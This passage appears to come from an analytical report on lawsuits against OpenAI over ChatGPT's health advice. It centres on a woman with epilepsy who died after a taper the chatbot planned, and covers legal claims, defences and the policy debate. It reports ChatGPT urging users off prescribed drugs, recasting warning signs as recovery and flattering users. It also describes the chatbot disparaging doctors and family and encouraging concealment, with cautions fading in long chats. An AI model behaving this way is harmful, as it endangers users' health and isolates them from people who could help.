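Doctors have also published the case of a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations after taking sodium bromide for three months, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Bromism is poisoning by bromide, which doctors once used as a sedative and to treat epilepsy. Newser's *Maybe Don't Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (2025) reports that the man had been worried about table salt and had asked ChatGPT about removing it from his diet.

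The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so its role in the case rests on his account. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer included bromide. *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* notes that the chatbot didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct as chemistry but dangerous as dietary advice.

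None of these three cases involved stopping a prescribed drug. The case of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant whom the New York Times interviewed in June 2025, is closer to Wan's taper. Torres had come to suspect he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug and to see less of other people. He did, and survived. Torres was delusional, whereas Wan had a practical reason for wanting to take less lamotrigine. But both had told ChatGPT what they were taking, and it encouraged them to stop without involving a doctor.

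### Comparing the cases

| | Wan | Nelson | Winters | Man with bromism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly GPT-4o | An earlier model, then GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Unconfirmed |
| Length of use | Three years, with the taper in the last four weeks | About two years | 13 months up to the embolism | Unknown; took bromide for three months |
| Advice | Stop a prescribed drug | Doses and combinations of recreational drugs | A diagnosis and a plan for recovering at home | Probably a substitute for salt |
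| Warnings | Early caution, then occasional ones | Refusals at first; a warning on the last night | Referral to a doctor in 2024, few later | Unknown |
| Injury | Death from SUDEP | Death from an overdose | Pulmonary embolism | Bromide poisoning |
| Link between advice and injury | Probable, but she already had seizures | He took the drugs discussed, but with alcohol | Immobility, a delayed diagnosis or both | Bromide clearly caused the illness; ChatGPT's role rests on his account |
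| Stage | Sued 27 October 2026; no ruling on the facts | Sued 12 May 2026; no ruling on the facts reported | Sued 22 July 2026; no ruling on the facts reported | No suit reported |

ChatGPT's cautions became weaker in all three cases, but perhaps for different reasons. With Wan this happened within hours, so the conversation itself is the most likely cause. Nelson's early refusals came from an older model. Winters's lawyers blame his growing reliance on ChatGPT, but they also list several updates to GPT-4o between October 2024 and the following summer, any of which could have made it less likely to mention a doctor. Asking each version his questions in a new chat would help separate the two explanations.

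The most striking similarity is between the cases of Wan and Winters. ChatGPT told Wan that her trouble with reading came from her brain learning to regulate itself, and told Winters that his dizziness was his nervous system "recalibrating". In both cases, it presented a warning sign as evidence of recovery. It also used language that suited each of them, using the phrase "low-power mode" with Wan, an engineer, and telling Winters that God had not designed his body "to endlessly fail".

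ChatGPT also undermined people who might have intervened. It portrayed Wan's doctors as too cautious and Winters's wife and congregation as people who didn't understand his illness. There is less evidence of this with Nelson, who had told his mother about his drinking and visited a clinic with her the day before he died. The published messages don't show ChatGPT discouraging him from doing either.

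The danger was easiest to foresee in Wan's case, because she had told ChatGPT that she had epilepsy and was coming off her medication for it. Winters's dizziness could have had many causes, and even the emergency staff who saw him thought he was stable. Nelson was taking drugs without a doctor's supervision and may have been using 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom, so ChatGPT couldn't know exactly what was in his body.

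### The wider group of lawsuits

Most suits against OpenAI over harm to users or other people don't concern medical advice. Matt and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against the company on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) summarises their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but also advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. Accounts of Wan's logs describe a similar mixture.

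By 4 September 2026 OpenAI was facing more than 50 such suits, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), but Global News reports that 37 suits concern a single event, the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Those plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of assisting the shooter and failing to alert the police. The remaining suits usually concern suicide, delusions or other mental health crises, as do all seven filed on one day in November 2025.

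State governments have also raised concerns about ChatGPT's medical advice. On 14 October 2026, 13 days before Wan's parents sued, eight states filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued later in October over a chatbot that, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, often gives harmful advice.

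The eight October suits are not independent findings. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they give bad medical advice as one of several examples.

### What individual cases can and can't show

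A single well-documented conversation can prove that a failure is possible. If the Times's excerpts are accurate, GPT-4o could tell a person with severe epilepsy to stay off her medication, regardless of OpenAI's rules. A full log can also show how the failure developed, including what the user asked for and which warnings she received, details that test scores rarely provide.

These cases can't show how often such failures happen. Calculating a rate would require the number of dangerous answers and the number of people who asked similar questions, and nobody outside OpenAI has either. The known cases are only a minimum, because many injured people never connect their injury with a chatbot or never tell anyone they used one.

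Timing alone is also weak evidence. If 1 in 2,000 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users has a pulmonary embolism each year, a rate within the usual range for the general population, about 2,200 will have one each week. Many of them would have asked ChatGPT about their symptoms beforehand, even if all its answers were perfect. The evidence in Winters's case is stronger because his messages contain specific advice to do something that can lead to clots.

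Lawyers and journalists also choose which cases the public hears about. Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, says on its website who may have a claim. A firm is unlikely to take a case in which ChatGPT kept telling the user to go to hospital, so fading cautions would be common in lawsuits even if they were rare in ordinary use. Tech Justice Law helped bring both the Nelson and Winters suits, which may make the two accounts look more alike than they are. Its lawyers wrote that OpenAI's conduct had caused "fatal injury" in California to Winters, who is alive and lives in Florida. The phrase was probably left over from another complaint.

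Some evidence from outside the lawsuits supports the pattern. In August 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers, and PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned them and then gave them detailed, personalised plans. The researchers were looking for bad answers, so their test can't show how often ordinary users get them either. But the test makes it less likely that lawyers created the pattern by picking unusual cases.

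The good outcomes that reach the public are also a selected group, and a drug taper that goes well gives nobody a reason to sue. WBHM's *ChatGPT saved my life* reports that Bethany Crystal asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs. ChatGPT told her to get immediate care for a possible bleeding risk, and doctors found a rare autoimmune disorder. *Debugging my doctor* describes a patient's use of ChatGPT to plan a slower taper of a prescribed drug. The patient explained the schedule to their doctor, who agreed to prescribe accordingly. The plan resembles Wan's, except that a doctor had the chance to reject it.

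OpenAI could produce much better evidence from its own records. It could draw a random sample of whole conversations in which people ask about stopping a prescribed drug, remove identifying details and have independent doctors grade the advice. If 300 such conversations contained no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers would probably be below about 1 per cent (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). To count injuries too, researchers would need to link the conversations to medical records, with the users' consent.

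## The legal claims and what the parents must prove

Wan's parents must prove that OpenAI is more likely than not legally responsible for Wan's death. They don't have to show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. They could lose even if every published excerpt is accurate, because it is still unsettled whether a chatbot's answers fall under the rules for defective products or the rules that protect speech.

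### The eight claims

EconoTimes names only three of the eight claims in the complaint: negligence, product liability and wrongful death. The coverage does not make clear whether practising medicine without a licence is a separate claim or part of the negligence claim.

Lawyers usually split product liability into several claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another suit in the same court, lists strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, as well as negligence on both grounds. Wan's parents have different lawyers, so that list only suggests what their claims may be.

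The parents' request for punitive damages is a better clue that they have also pleaded a survival action, in which relatives pursue the claim the dead person could have brought had she lived. California allows punitive damages in a survival action but not for wrongful death itself, so the parents have probably pleaded both, as Zane Shamblin's family did in the suit over his suicide (McGuireWoods, 2025).

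### Defective design

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

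Jurors might readily agree that nobody expects a chatbot to tell a woman with severe epilepsy to stay off her medication. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the first test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI would say a language model is too complicated for that. The parents could answer that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week and have a fair idea of what it should do.

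The risk-benefit test looks more promising for the parents, because they can point to safer designs. By January 2026 OpenAI was already sending some messages from acutely distressed users to a newer model, and it could have done the same with questions about stopping a prescribed drug. OpenAI would reply that a more cautious model also refuses more reasonable questions, which is a serious drawback when so many people ask about their health.

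Pusateri's statement that newer models are better could hurt OpenAI. GPT-5 had been available since August 2025, so the parents can argue that the company was offering a safer product alongside the one Wan used. California also lets juries hear about later safety improvements in strict liability cases, although plaintiffs generally can't use them to prove negligence.

The parents can also use OpenAI's Model Spec. A court may admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what the company considered necessary, though those rules don't set the legal standard. The Model Spec is weaker evidence of what was possible, because OpenAI could publish a target without knowing how to make GPT-4o meet it.

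The family's lawyer has described the defect as the way ChatGPT converses. He told reporters that the model used what people told it to present itself as a "comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide", WPXI reports. This framing is shrewd because a complaint about a system that adapts to each user and wins their trust looks more like a complaint about a product, and less like one about speech, than a complaint about one false sentence would.

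### Failure to warn

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that it knew of, or that experts could have known of, and that ordinary users wouldn't recognise. The parents have good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, because it admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. They can argue that the app itself should have warned Wan about this.

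OpenAI would answer that it did warn her. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and in its terms OpenAI tells users not to rely on it in place of professional advice. This answer is incomplete because a general notice about mistakes doesn't warn users that the model may become less careful the longer they talk to it.

Causation is the harder part of this claim. Some states presume that a person would have followed a proper warning, but a California appeal court declined to adopt that presumption in *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010). The parents would need evidence that a warning would have changed what Wan did. OpenAI could point out that ChatGPT sometimes told her to consult a doctor and she continued the taper anyway. The parents could reply that ChatGPT mixed those cautions with far more reassurance.

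### Negligence

To prove negligence, the parents must show that OpenAI had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused Wan's death. If the judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, negligence may be the main claim left.

California law imposes a general duty of ordinary care, with limited exceptions that depend partly on how foreseeable the harm was. OpenAI has already contested foreseeability in another case, which a woman brought over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

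That argument fits Wan's case badly. The gunman was a user who harmed other people, whereas in Wan's case the person harmed was the user, and she had told ChatGPT about her illness, her drug and the taper. OpenAI can say that no employee read those messages, but the parents don't need to show that anyone did, because their claim is about how the company built and tested a product that it knew people consulted about their health.

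The parents' best evidence of carelessness may be OpenAI's decision to keep offering GPT-4o to paying customers after finding that it handled mental health emergencies worse than GPT-5. That finding wasn't about medication, so they would want internal tests in which GPT-4o answered questions like hers. If OpenAI never ran such tests, the parents could argue that it should have.

### Wrongful death and punitive damages

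Wrongful death has no separate standard of fault, so the parents can win the claim if they prove that negligence or a defective product caused the death. In California, parents can bring the claim when their child leaves no spouse, domestic partner or descendants. They can recover for lost companionship and financial support, but not for grief.

To win punitive damages, the parents would have to show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensation. Malice can include knowingly disregarding a danger to people's safety, but carelessness in training GPT-4o would not be enough. A company has to pay punitive damages only if a senior decision-maker took part in the misconduct or approved it.

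### Practising medicine without a licence

Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a licence. ChatGPT allegedly gave Wan a dosing timetable for a named drug, which is close to prescribing, and interpreted her blank spell, which is close to diagnosis.

OpenAI can object that the legislature had human healers in mind and that software giving answers is more like a medical handbook. But ChatGPT, unlike a handbook, fitted its plan to Wan's dose and symptoms. Being a company doesn't help OpenAI either, since companies can't hold a California medical licence. A further difficulty for the parents is that Wan was in Seattle, and a court might read a California licensing law as covering only patients in California.

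Section 2052 doesn't itself let an injured person sue. Plaintiffs usually get around this by using a rule in the Evidence Code. Under that rule, courts presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes a person it was meant to protect the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The *Lines* complaint seems to rely on this rule, because it includes a claim headed "Negligence (Cal. Business Code)".

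Even then, breaking a licensing law is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence wasn't evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly. California courts don't have to follow that case, but its reasoning is sound. Wan was in danger because the advice was bad, and the same advice from a licensed neurologist would have been just as dangerous. The allegation may describe how ChatGPT behaved more than it helps prove that ChatGPT caused her death.

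The unlicensed practice claim could increase the family's damages, because California triples damages when an unlicensed person causes an injury by providing a service that needs a healthcare licence. But the state caps the increase at $10,000, which is trivial beside a wrongful death award. If the family wins, the court may also make the other side pay their legal fees, which could matter much more.

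Other plaintiffs are making the same allegation. CBS News reported that Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, and its article *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit over advice on a man's mental health treatment. A judge may therefore decide whether section 2052 covers a chatbot before Wan's case reaches that question.

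### The California laws of January 2026

Two California laws on AI took effect on 1 January 2026, about two weeks before the reported start of the taper. The first, AB 489, bars developers from using wording in an AI system's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice.

AB 489 was in force during the taper, but it doesn't fit the published excerpts well. It covers AI that calls itself a doctor or suggests that one is behind its answers, and doesn't ban medical advice from AI in general. ChatGPT gave Wan confident medical advice but, as far as anyone has reported, did neither of those things. The law would matter more if the full logs contained a phrase such as "as your neurologist".

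AB 489 also leaves enforcement to the state's licensing boards and gives private individuals no right to sue. The parents could try to use it indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices even when the underlying law gives them no right to sue. They would have to show that Wan lost money or property, and her subscription fees might count. The Unfair Competition Law provides for refunds and court orders but not damages, so it might support the parents' request for changes to ChatGPT. It is unclear from the coverage whether they have made a claim under it.

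The other law, AB 316, is more useful to the parents. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by saying that GPT-4o came up with the advice by itself.

The taper, the death and the lawsuit all came after AB 316 took effect, so there should be little dispute about timing. The antidepressant exchange in 2025 came earlier, but the parents are suing over the death. The law removes only one defence, so OpenAI can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that the advice didn't cause the death, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

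### The case against Sam Altman

As chief executive, Altman would be personally liable under California law only if he took part in the wrongful conduct, directed it or approved it. The Florida Attorney General similarly seeks to hold him liable in the state's own suit for "reckless and willful conduct as founder and CEO".

Families in some earlier suits allege that Altman rushed the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, leaving about a week for safety testing. Even if this is true, its connection to Wan's death is remote, because OpenAI had changed GPT-4o several times by January 2026 and more testing in 2024 might not have affected what she read.

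Some of Altman's posts on X are more relevant to the claim against him. In April 2025 he wrote that recent updates had made GPT-4o too "sycophant-y", and in August he announced that subscribers could keep using it after GPT-5 launched. The parents can argue that he knew about the flaw and personally helped to keep the model available. But his April post was about updates that OpenAI then withdrew, and neither post shows that he knew GPT-4o might encourage people to stop taking medication. Unless internal emails or meeting notes provide stronger evidence, the claim against him looks much weaker than the one against the company.

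His role could still matter even if the judge dismisses him from the case. Punitive damages against OpenAI depend on what its senior people knew and approved, and he is the most senior of them.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Since OpenAI's press statement sets out no legal defence, its other cases and general law are the best guide to what it will argue.

Strict liability covers products but not services or ideas. The closest precedent for OpenAI may be *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a reference book, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book wasn't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. OpenAI could argue that Wan also relied on bad information.

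But unlike the publisher, which hadn't written the book, OpenAI built the system that wrote the advice. The court also suggested that software might be different when it fails to work as designed. ChatGPT also kept reassuring Wan each time she reported a new symptom, which a book couldn't have done.

Judges have since disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge handling suits over social media addiction had dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims go ahead. A San Francisco judge could follow either approach.

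### Free speech and Section 230

OpenAI may also argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech under the First Amendment, which would limit a court's power to punish the company for them. The argument has some force, because people have a right to receive information about their health, and the threat of damages could lead companies to withhold useful answers.

The defendants in *Garcia* made a similar argument. The judge wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case, which left the question open. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) overstated the ruling when it reported that she had rejected the argument.

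Even if ChatGPT's output is speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech from liability. A doctor who negligently tells a patient to stop taking a drug can be liable for malpractice even though the advice was speech. The parents' claim for damages over personal advice to one patient is easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than their request that a judge decide how ChatGPT should answer everyone's medical questions. The judge might narrow that request.

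Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. This is why a website is usually not liable for its users' posts. OpenAI raised Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' suit in November 2025, so it may do the same here.

Section 230 is probably one of OpenAI's weaker defences. It doesn't protect a company that helped to create the information, and GPT-4o wrote the timetables itself. OpenAI could argue that the model drew on other people's writing and on what Wan typed, but by that reasoning hardly anyone creates anything. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond what the law protects, though his remark wasn't a ruling. *Garcia* is no guide on this point because Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked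 Conway to dismiss the case.

### The terms of use

In the Raine case OpenAI also relied on its terms of use and blamed the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Some of that defence depended on his age and on the rules about self-harm, neither of which applies to Wan. The relevant term for her is that users should not treat ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice".

OpenAI has had some success with its disclaimers. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued it for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about false output. But the journalist in that case doubted the answer and checked it, whereas Wan acted on what ChatGPT told her.

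The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to what the user paid in the previous year or $100, whichever is more. For somebody paying $20 a month, that is $240. California courts are unlikely to enforce this limit in a case like this one, because they don't let manufacturers contract out of strict liability for injuries to consumers, and state law voids contracts that excuse deliberate harm.

An arbitration clause in the US terms could cause more trouble, because it would have a private arbitrator decide the dispute instead of a jury. The survival action was originally Wan's claim, so OpenAI could argue that her estate is bound by her agreement. The wrongful death claim belongs to her parents, who didn't agree to the clause, and California courts don't usually bind relatives in such cases. There is an exception for malpractice claims against healthcare providers, but OpenAI would have difficulty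 claiming to be one while denying that ChatGPT practised medicine.

### Wan's own choices

OpenAI will probably argue that Wan was an intelligent adult who decided to stop her medication, hid this from her doctors and declined a blood test. In California, this would normally reduce the damages without defeating the claim. The jury assigns each side a share of the fault, and the court reduces the award by the dead person's share. If jurors valued the parents' loss at $2 million and found Wan 40 per cent at fault, OpenAI would owe $1.2 million. The same rule applies to strict liability claims.

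Her share of the fault is hard to determine. If ChatGPT encouraged the concealment, as the complaint alleges, OpenAI would be blaming her for following its product's advice. But in 2025 she was the first to raise the idea of deceiving her doctor, and she knew she had severe epilepsy. Jurors could reasonably hold her partly responsible.

To defeat the claim altogether, OpenAI would need to show that Wan's decisions were so unusual that the company shouldn't be liable for the result. That is hard to argue when ChatGPT had helped to plan them. The argument is stronger in suicide cases, because courts have sometimes treated a deliberate suicide as breaking the causal link between a defendant's mistake and the death. Wan, however, was trying to prepare for job interviews, and there is no sign that she wanted to die.

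### Causation under the "substantial factor" test

Under California law, the parents must prove that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The parents, who allege that the taper contributed to Wan's death, therefore don't have to rule out a contribution from poor sleep or stress.

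The test still requires the parents to show that Wan would probably have survived otherwise, since conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. When the evidence is statistical, courts often look for a risk that has more than doubled, because the cause in question accounts for most of the deaths only above that threshold. In 1995 a federal appeal court applied this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects. The main estimates for people who stop or miss epilepsy drugs are above the threshold, but the low end of the range from the placebo trials is below it. The parents' experts will therefore want to rely on Wan's own history and the timing of her death as well as these estimates.

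They also have to connect ChatGPT to the taper. Suppose jurors think it 75 per cent likely that the taper caused her death, and 60 per cent likely that she wouldn't have completed it without ChatGPT. If the two questions are independent, the chance that ChatGPT's advice led to her death is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 per cent. That is less than the "more likely than not" the parents need, even though each step meets that standard separately. Jurors don't normally calculate like this, but a good defence expert might raise the point.

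The parents can improve the second figure because it would be enough to prove that, with better answers, Wan would have told the doctor on 29 January, stopped the taper after the blank spell, or got medical help when she asked about restarting. They don't have to prove that she would never have lowered her dose. She asked about restarting so close to her death that even prompt treatment might have been too late, so the two earlier chances probably help the case more.

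### California law or Washington law

The parents sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but Wan lived, took her medication and died in Washington. The court will have to decide which state's law applies, and the choice could greatly affect the damages.

| Issue | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Available in a survival action | Not available unless a statute allows them |
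| Product liability | Strict liability and negligence as separate claims | A single claim under the state's product liability act |
| Parents who live abroad | Can sue if there is no closer family | Can benefit since a 2019 reform, but the estate's representative must bring the claim |
| A lost chance of survival of 50 per cent or less | No compensation | Compensation in medical malpractice cases |
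| Definition of practising medicine | Diagnosing, treating or prescribing | Also includes advising |

California judges first check whether the two states' laws differ on the disputed issue. If they do, the judge considers the purpose of each state's law and applies the law of the state whose policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied. Judges can decide this issue by issue, so California law might govern punitive damages while Washington law governs other issues.

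The parents have a good argument for applying California law to punitive damages. California uses these damages to deter misconduct, and OpenAI made its decisions about GPT-4o there. Washington's rule mainly protects defendants from such awards, and Washington has less reason to protect an out-of-state company for decisions it made in California. OpenAI's terms also choose California law. If the company relies on those terms to limit what it owes, it will have a harder time arguing that Washington law should protect it from punitive damages.

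Washington law would have some advantages for the parents. Its definition of practising medicine is easier than California's to apply to a chatbot that advises a patient. If a court treated the case like medical malpractice, the parents might also recover some damages even if better advice would have given Wan less than a 50% chance of surviving. But they could lose the benefit of AB 316, a California law.

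### Rulings so far and the coordinated cases

*Garcia* is the best-known ruling on a chatbot and a death, but it has limited weight. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed the family's allegations were true. A ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida also doesn't bind a California court. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

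OpenAI has also failed to end one of the suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That lets the suit proceed but doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the deaths. The mother's estate has a separate suit among the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

Those coordinated cases are likely to matter most to Wan's parents. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that there were initially 13, while MLex and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) report 12. One plaintiffs' lawyer objected to coordinating the cases, understandably, because a family with a strong case may not want to wait for the others or share control of it.

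The order coordinating the cases was about managing them efficiently and didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) is therefore premature in presenting the coordination as a turning point that will rewrite product liability law for AI.

Later suits can join the group. Paul Hebert, who alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically, sued in San Francisco on 6 May and filed his case as related to the group, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. Wan's parents could do the same, but their case fits the group less well because they will need neurologists, while many other families need psychiatrists. Like those families, they allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to agree with people and keep them talking.

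If the case joins the coordinated proceeding, the judge's decision on whether ChatGPT is a product could settle that question for Wan's parents before anyone examines her medical records. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, still treated whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

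## The debate over who is responsible for chatbot medical advice

Wan's parents compare ChatGPT to an unlicensed doctor, Law360 reports. They argue that a company whose product gives someone a tailored dosing plan should either accept a clinician's duties or stop the product from giving such plans. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for Scott Winters, takes a similar view of his client's case, saying in Tech Justice Law's announcement of that suit that ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility".

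A neurologist who tapers a patient off an epilepsy drug has to review the patient's history, explain the risks, arrange follow-up and change the plan if it goes badly. ChatGPT can do some of this in conversation, but it couldn't test Wan's blood or examine her. If OpenAI had to meet a neurologist's standard, its only practical option would be to leave such tapers to doctors.

Companies can take on a doctor's duties for simpler tasks. In January 2026 Utah began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for some common long-term drugs. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system. Renewing a prescription is usually safer than withdrawing a drug, because the patient stays on a drug that a doctor has already chosen.

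OpenAI says that people benefit from help with health information and that ChatGPT doesn't replace care. Some clinicians take a similar view, including Stabile (2026), a physician who writes in *A Doctor's Take* that AI can be a helpful tool but shouldn't take the place of a doctor. Sim (2026) writes in *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* that patients use chatbots to research symptoms, understand test results and explore treatments.

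Some of those patients have epilepsy. In a post on a Mayo Clinic forum, *Using AI to support your life with epilepsy*, one describes severe "brain fog" that erodes short-term memory. The writer copes by carrying a notepad and using Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT every day. Wan also had trouble with her memory, and these aids are a way to manage that problem without changing the medication.

None of these uses requires a dosing plan, so OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from writing such plans and keep most of the benefits it describes. OpenAI's best reply is that dosing plans are hard to separate from other useful advice about doses. The patient in *Debugging my doctor* had a doctor who cut the dose of a drug too quickly and denied that the drug could cause certain symptoms, although its warnings listed them. ChatGPT helped the patient work out what was wrong. This is one person's account, and the doctor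 might tell it differently, but a chatbot that refused to discuss doses at all would have been no help.

### An adult's right to decide

Others would put more weight on Wan's own choice. A competent adult in the United States may refuse a drug even if refusing could kill her, so Poolos could not have forced Wan to keep taking lamotrigine. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes further in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), arguing that the reasons for letting patients refuse treatment are also reasons for letting them medicate themselves without a prescription. She wasn't writing about chatbots, but on her view it would be hard to object to a tool merely because it helped an adult act against medical advice.

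This argument depends on the adult knowing the risks. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor whose patient declines a recommended test must tell her what could happen without it. The patient had put off a smear test and died of cervical cancer. The ruling applies to doctors, but its reasoning is relevant to anyone who advises on a dangerous decision. The argument from Wan's own choice becomes much stronger if the full logs show that ChatGPT told her plainly that she could die, because without that warning she lacked the most important fact for her decision.

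Her ability to decide may also have changed. She made the plan in January, before the blank spells, and seizures can cloud judgement. Her decision then doesn't settle whether she was still choosing freely in February, when she was asking whether to go back on the drug.

### What doctors could have done

Lisa Knopf, medical director of epilepsy surgery at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, tells her patients that taking their medication is the most important way to manage epilepsy, according to Health News Hub's *4 Tips for Managing Your Epilepsy*. *Can You Actually Cure Epilepsy?*, from the same site, also quotes Knopf and says some people can eventually stop taking medication if their neurologist agrees. Neither article is about Wan or chatbots. Poolos's view that even a reduction was out of the question for Wan is consistent with this advice, which leaves the decision to a neurologist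 who knows the patient.

But patients are more likely to accept that decision if their doctors take side effects seriously. Frank Gilliam and colleagues (2004) gave 200 people with epilepsy a questionnaire about side effects, then ran a randomised trial with 62 who scored badly. Doctors who saw the scores changed the medication nearly three times as often as those who didn't, and their patients' side effects improved more. Evidently, side effects that a short questionnaire could reveal had been going untreated. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether anyone asked Wan systematically about her speech and memory.

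Short appointments make such problems easier to miss. Hannah Neprash and colleagues (2023) analysed about eight million American primary care visits and found that they lasted 19 minutes on average. A chatbot conversation has no set time limit, which helps explain why a patient with a complicated complaint might prefer one.

Patients hid things from doctors long before chatbots existed. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues (2018) surveyed two groups of American adults, totalling 4,510 people, and found that 81 per cent of one group and 61 per cent of the other had withheld relevant information from a clinician. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since Wan might have kept quiet about the taper anyway, but it's also a reason for chatbots not to encourage a habit that is already so common.

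Jeffries (2026), in *'That's what ChatGPT told me'*, reports that the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai are adapting to patients who arrive with diagnoses and questions from AI. Doctors could routinely ask whether patients have discussed their medication with a chatbot and whether they have reduced or missed any doses. Wan might have answered the second question truthfully if asked without reproach on 29 January. But Wan's doctors could not respond to a change they didn't know about, so better appointments would reduce the danger without lessening OpenAI's part in it.

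### The scale of health use

About a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 200 million people, ask it about healthcare each week, and 5 per cent, or about 40 million, do so every day, according to OpenAI data cited by EMARKETER. OpenAI also gives a figure of 230 million a week, which may be higher because it includes wellness questions. Neither figure measures how many of these people follow the advice.

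The World Health Organization estimates that about 50 million people have epilepsy, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the world's population. If the rate is the same among people who use ChatGPT for health questions, about 1.2 million of them have it. OpenAI could therefore expect ChatGPT to encounter users with epilepsy constantly, even if few have a case as severe as Wan's.

Both sides can cite these numbers. If ChatGPT's advice seriously injured only 1 in 100,000 of its weekly health users, it would injure 2,000 people a week, and if it persuaded the same share to get urgent care in time, it would help 2,000. The public doesn't know either rate, so heavy use doesn't show whether ChatGPT does more good than harm. But with so many users, a small mistake in a safety rule would affect a great many people, whether the rule is too loose or too strict.

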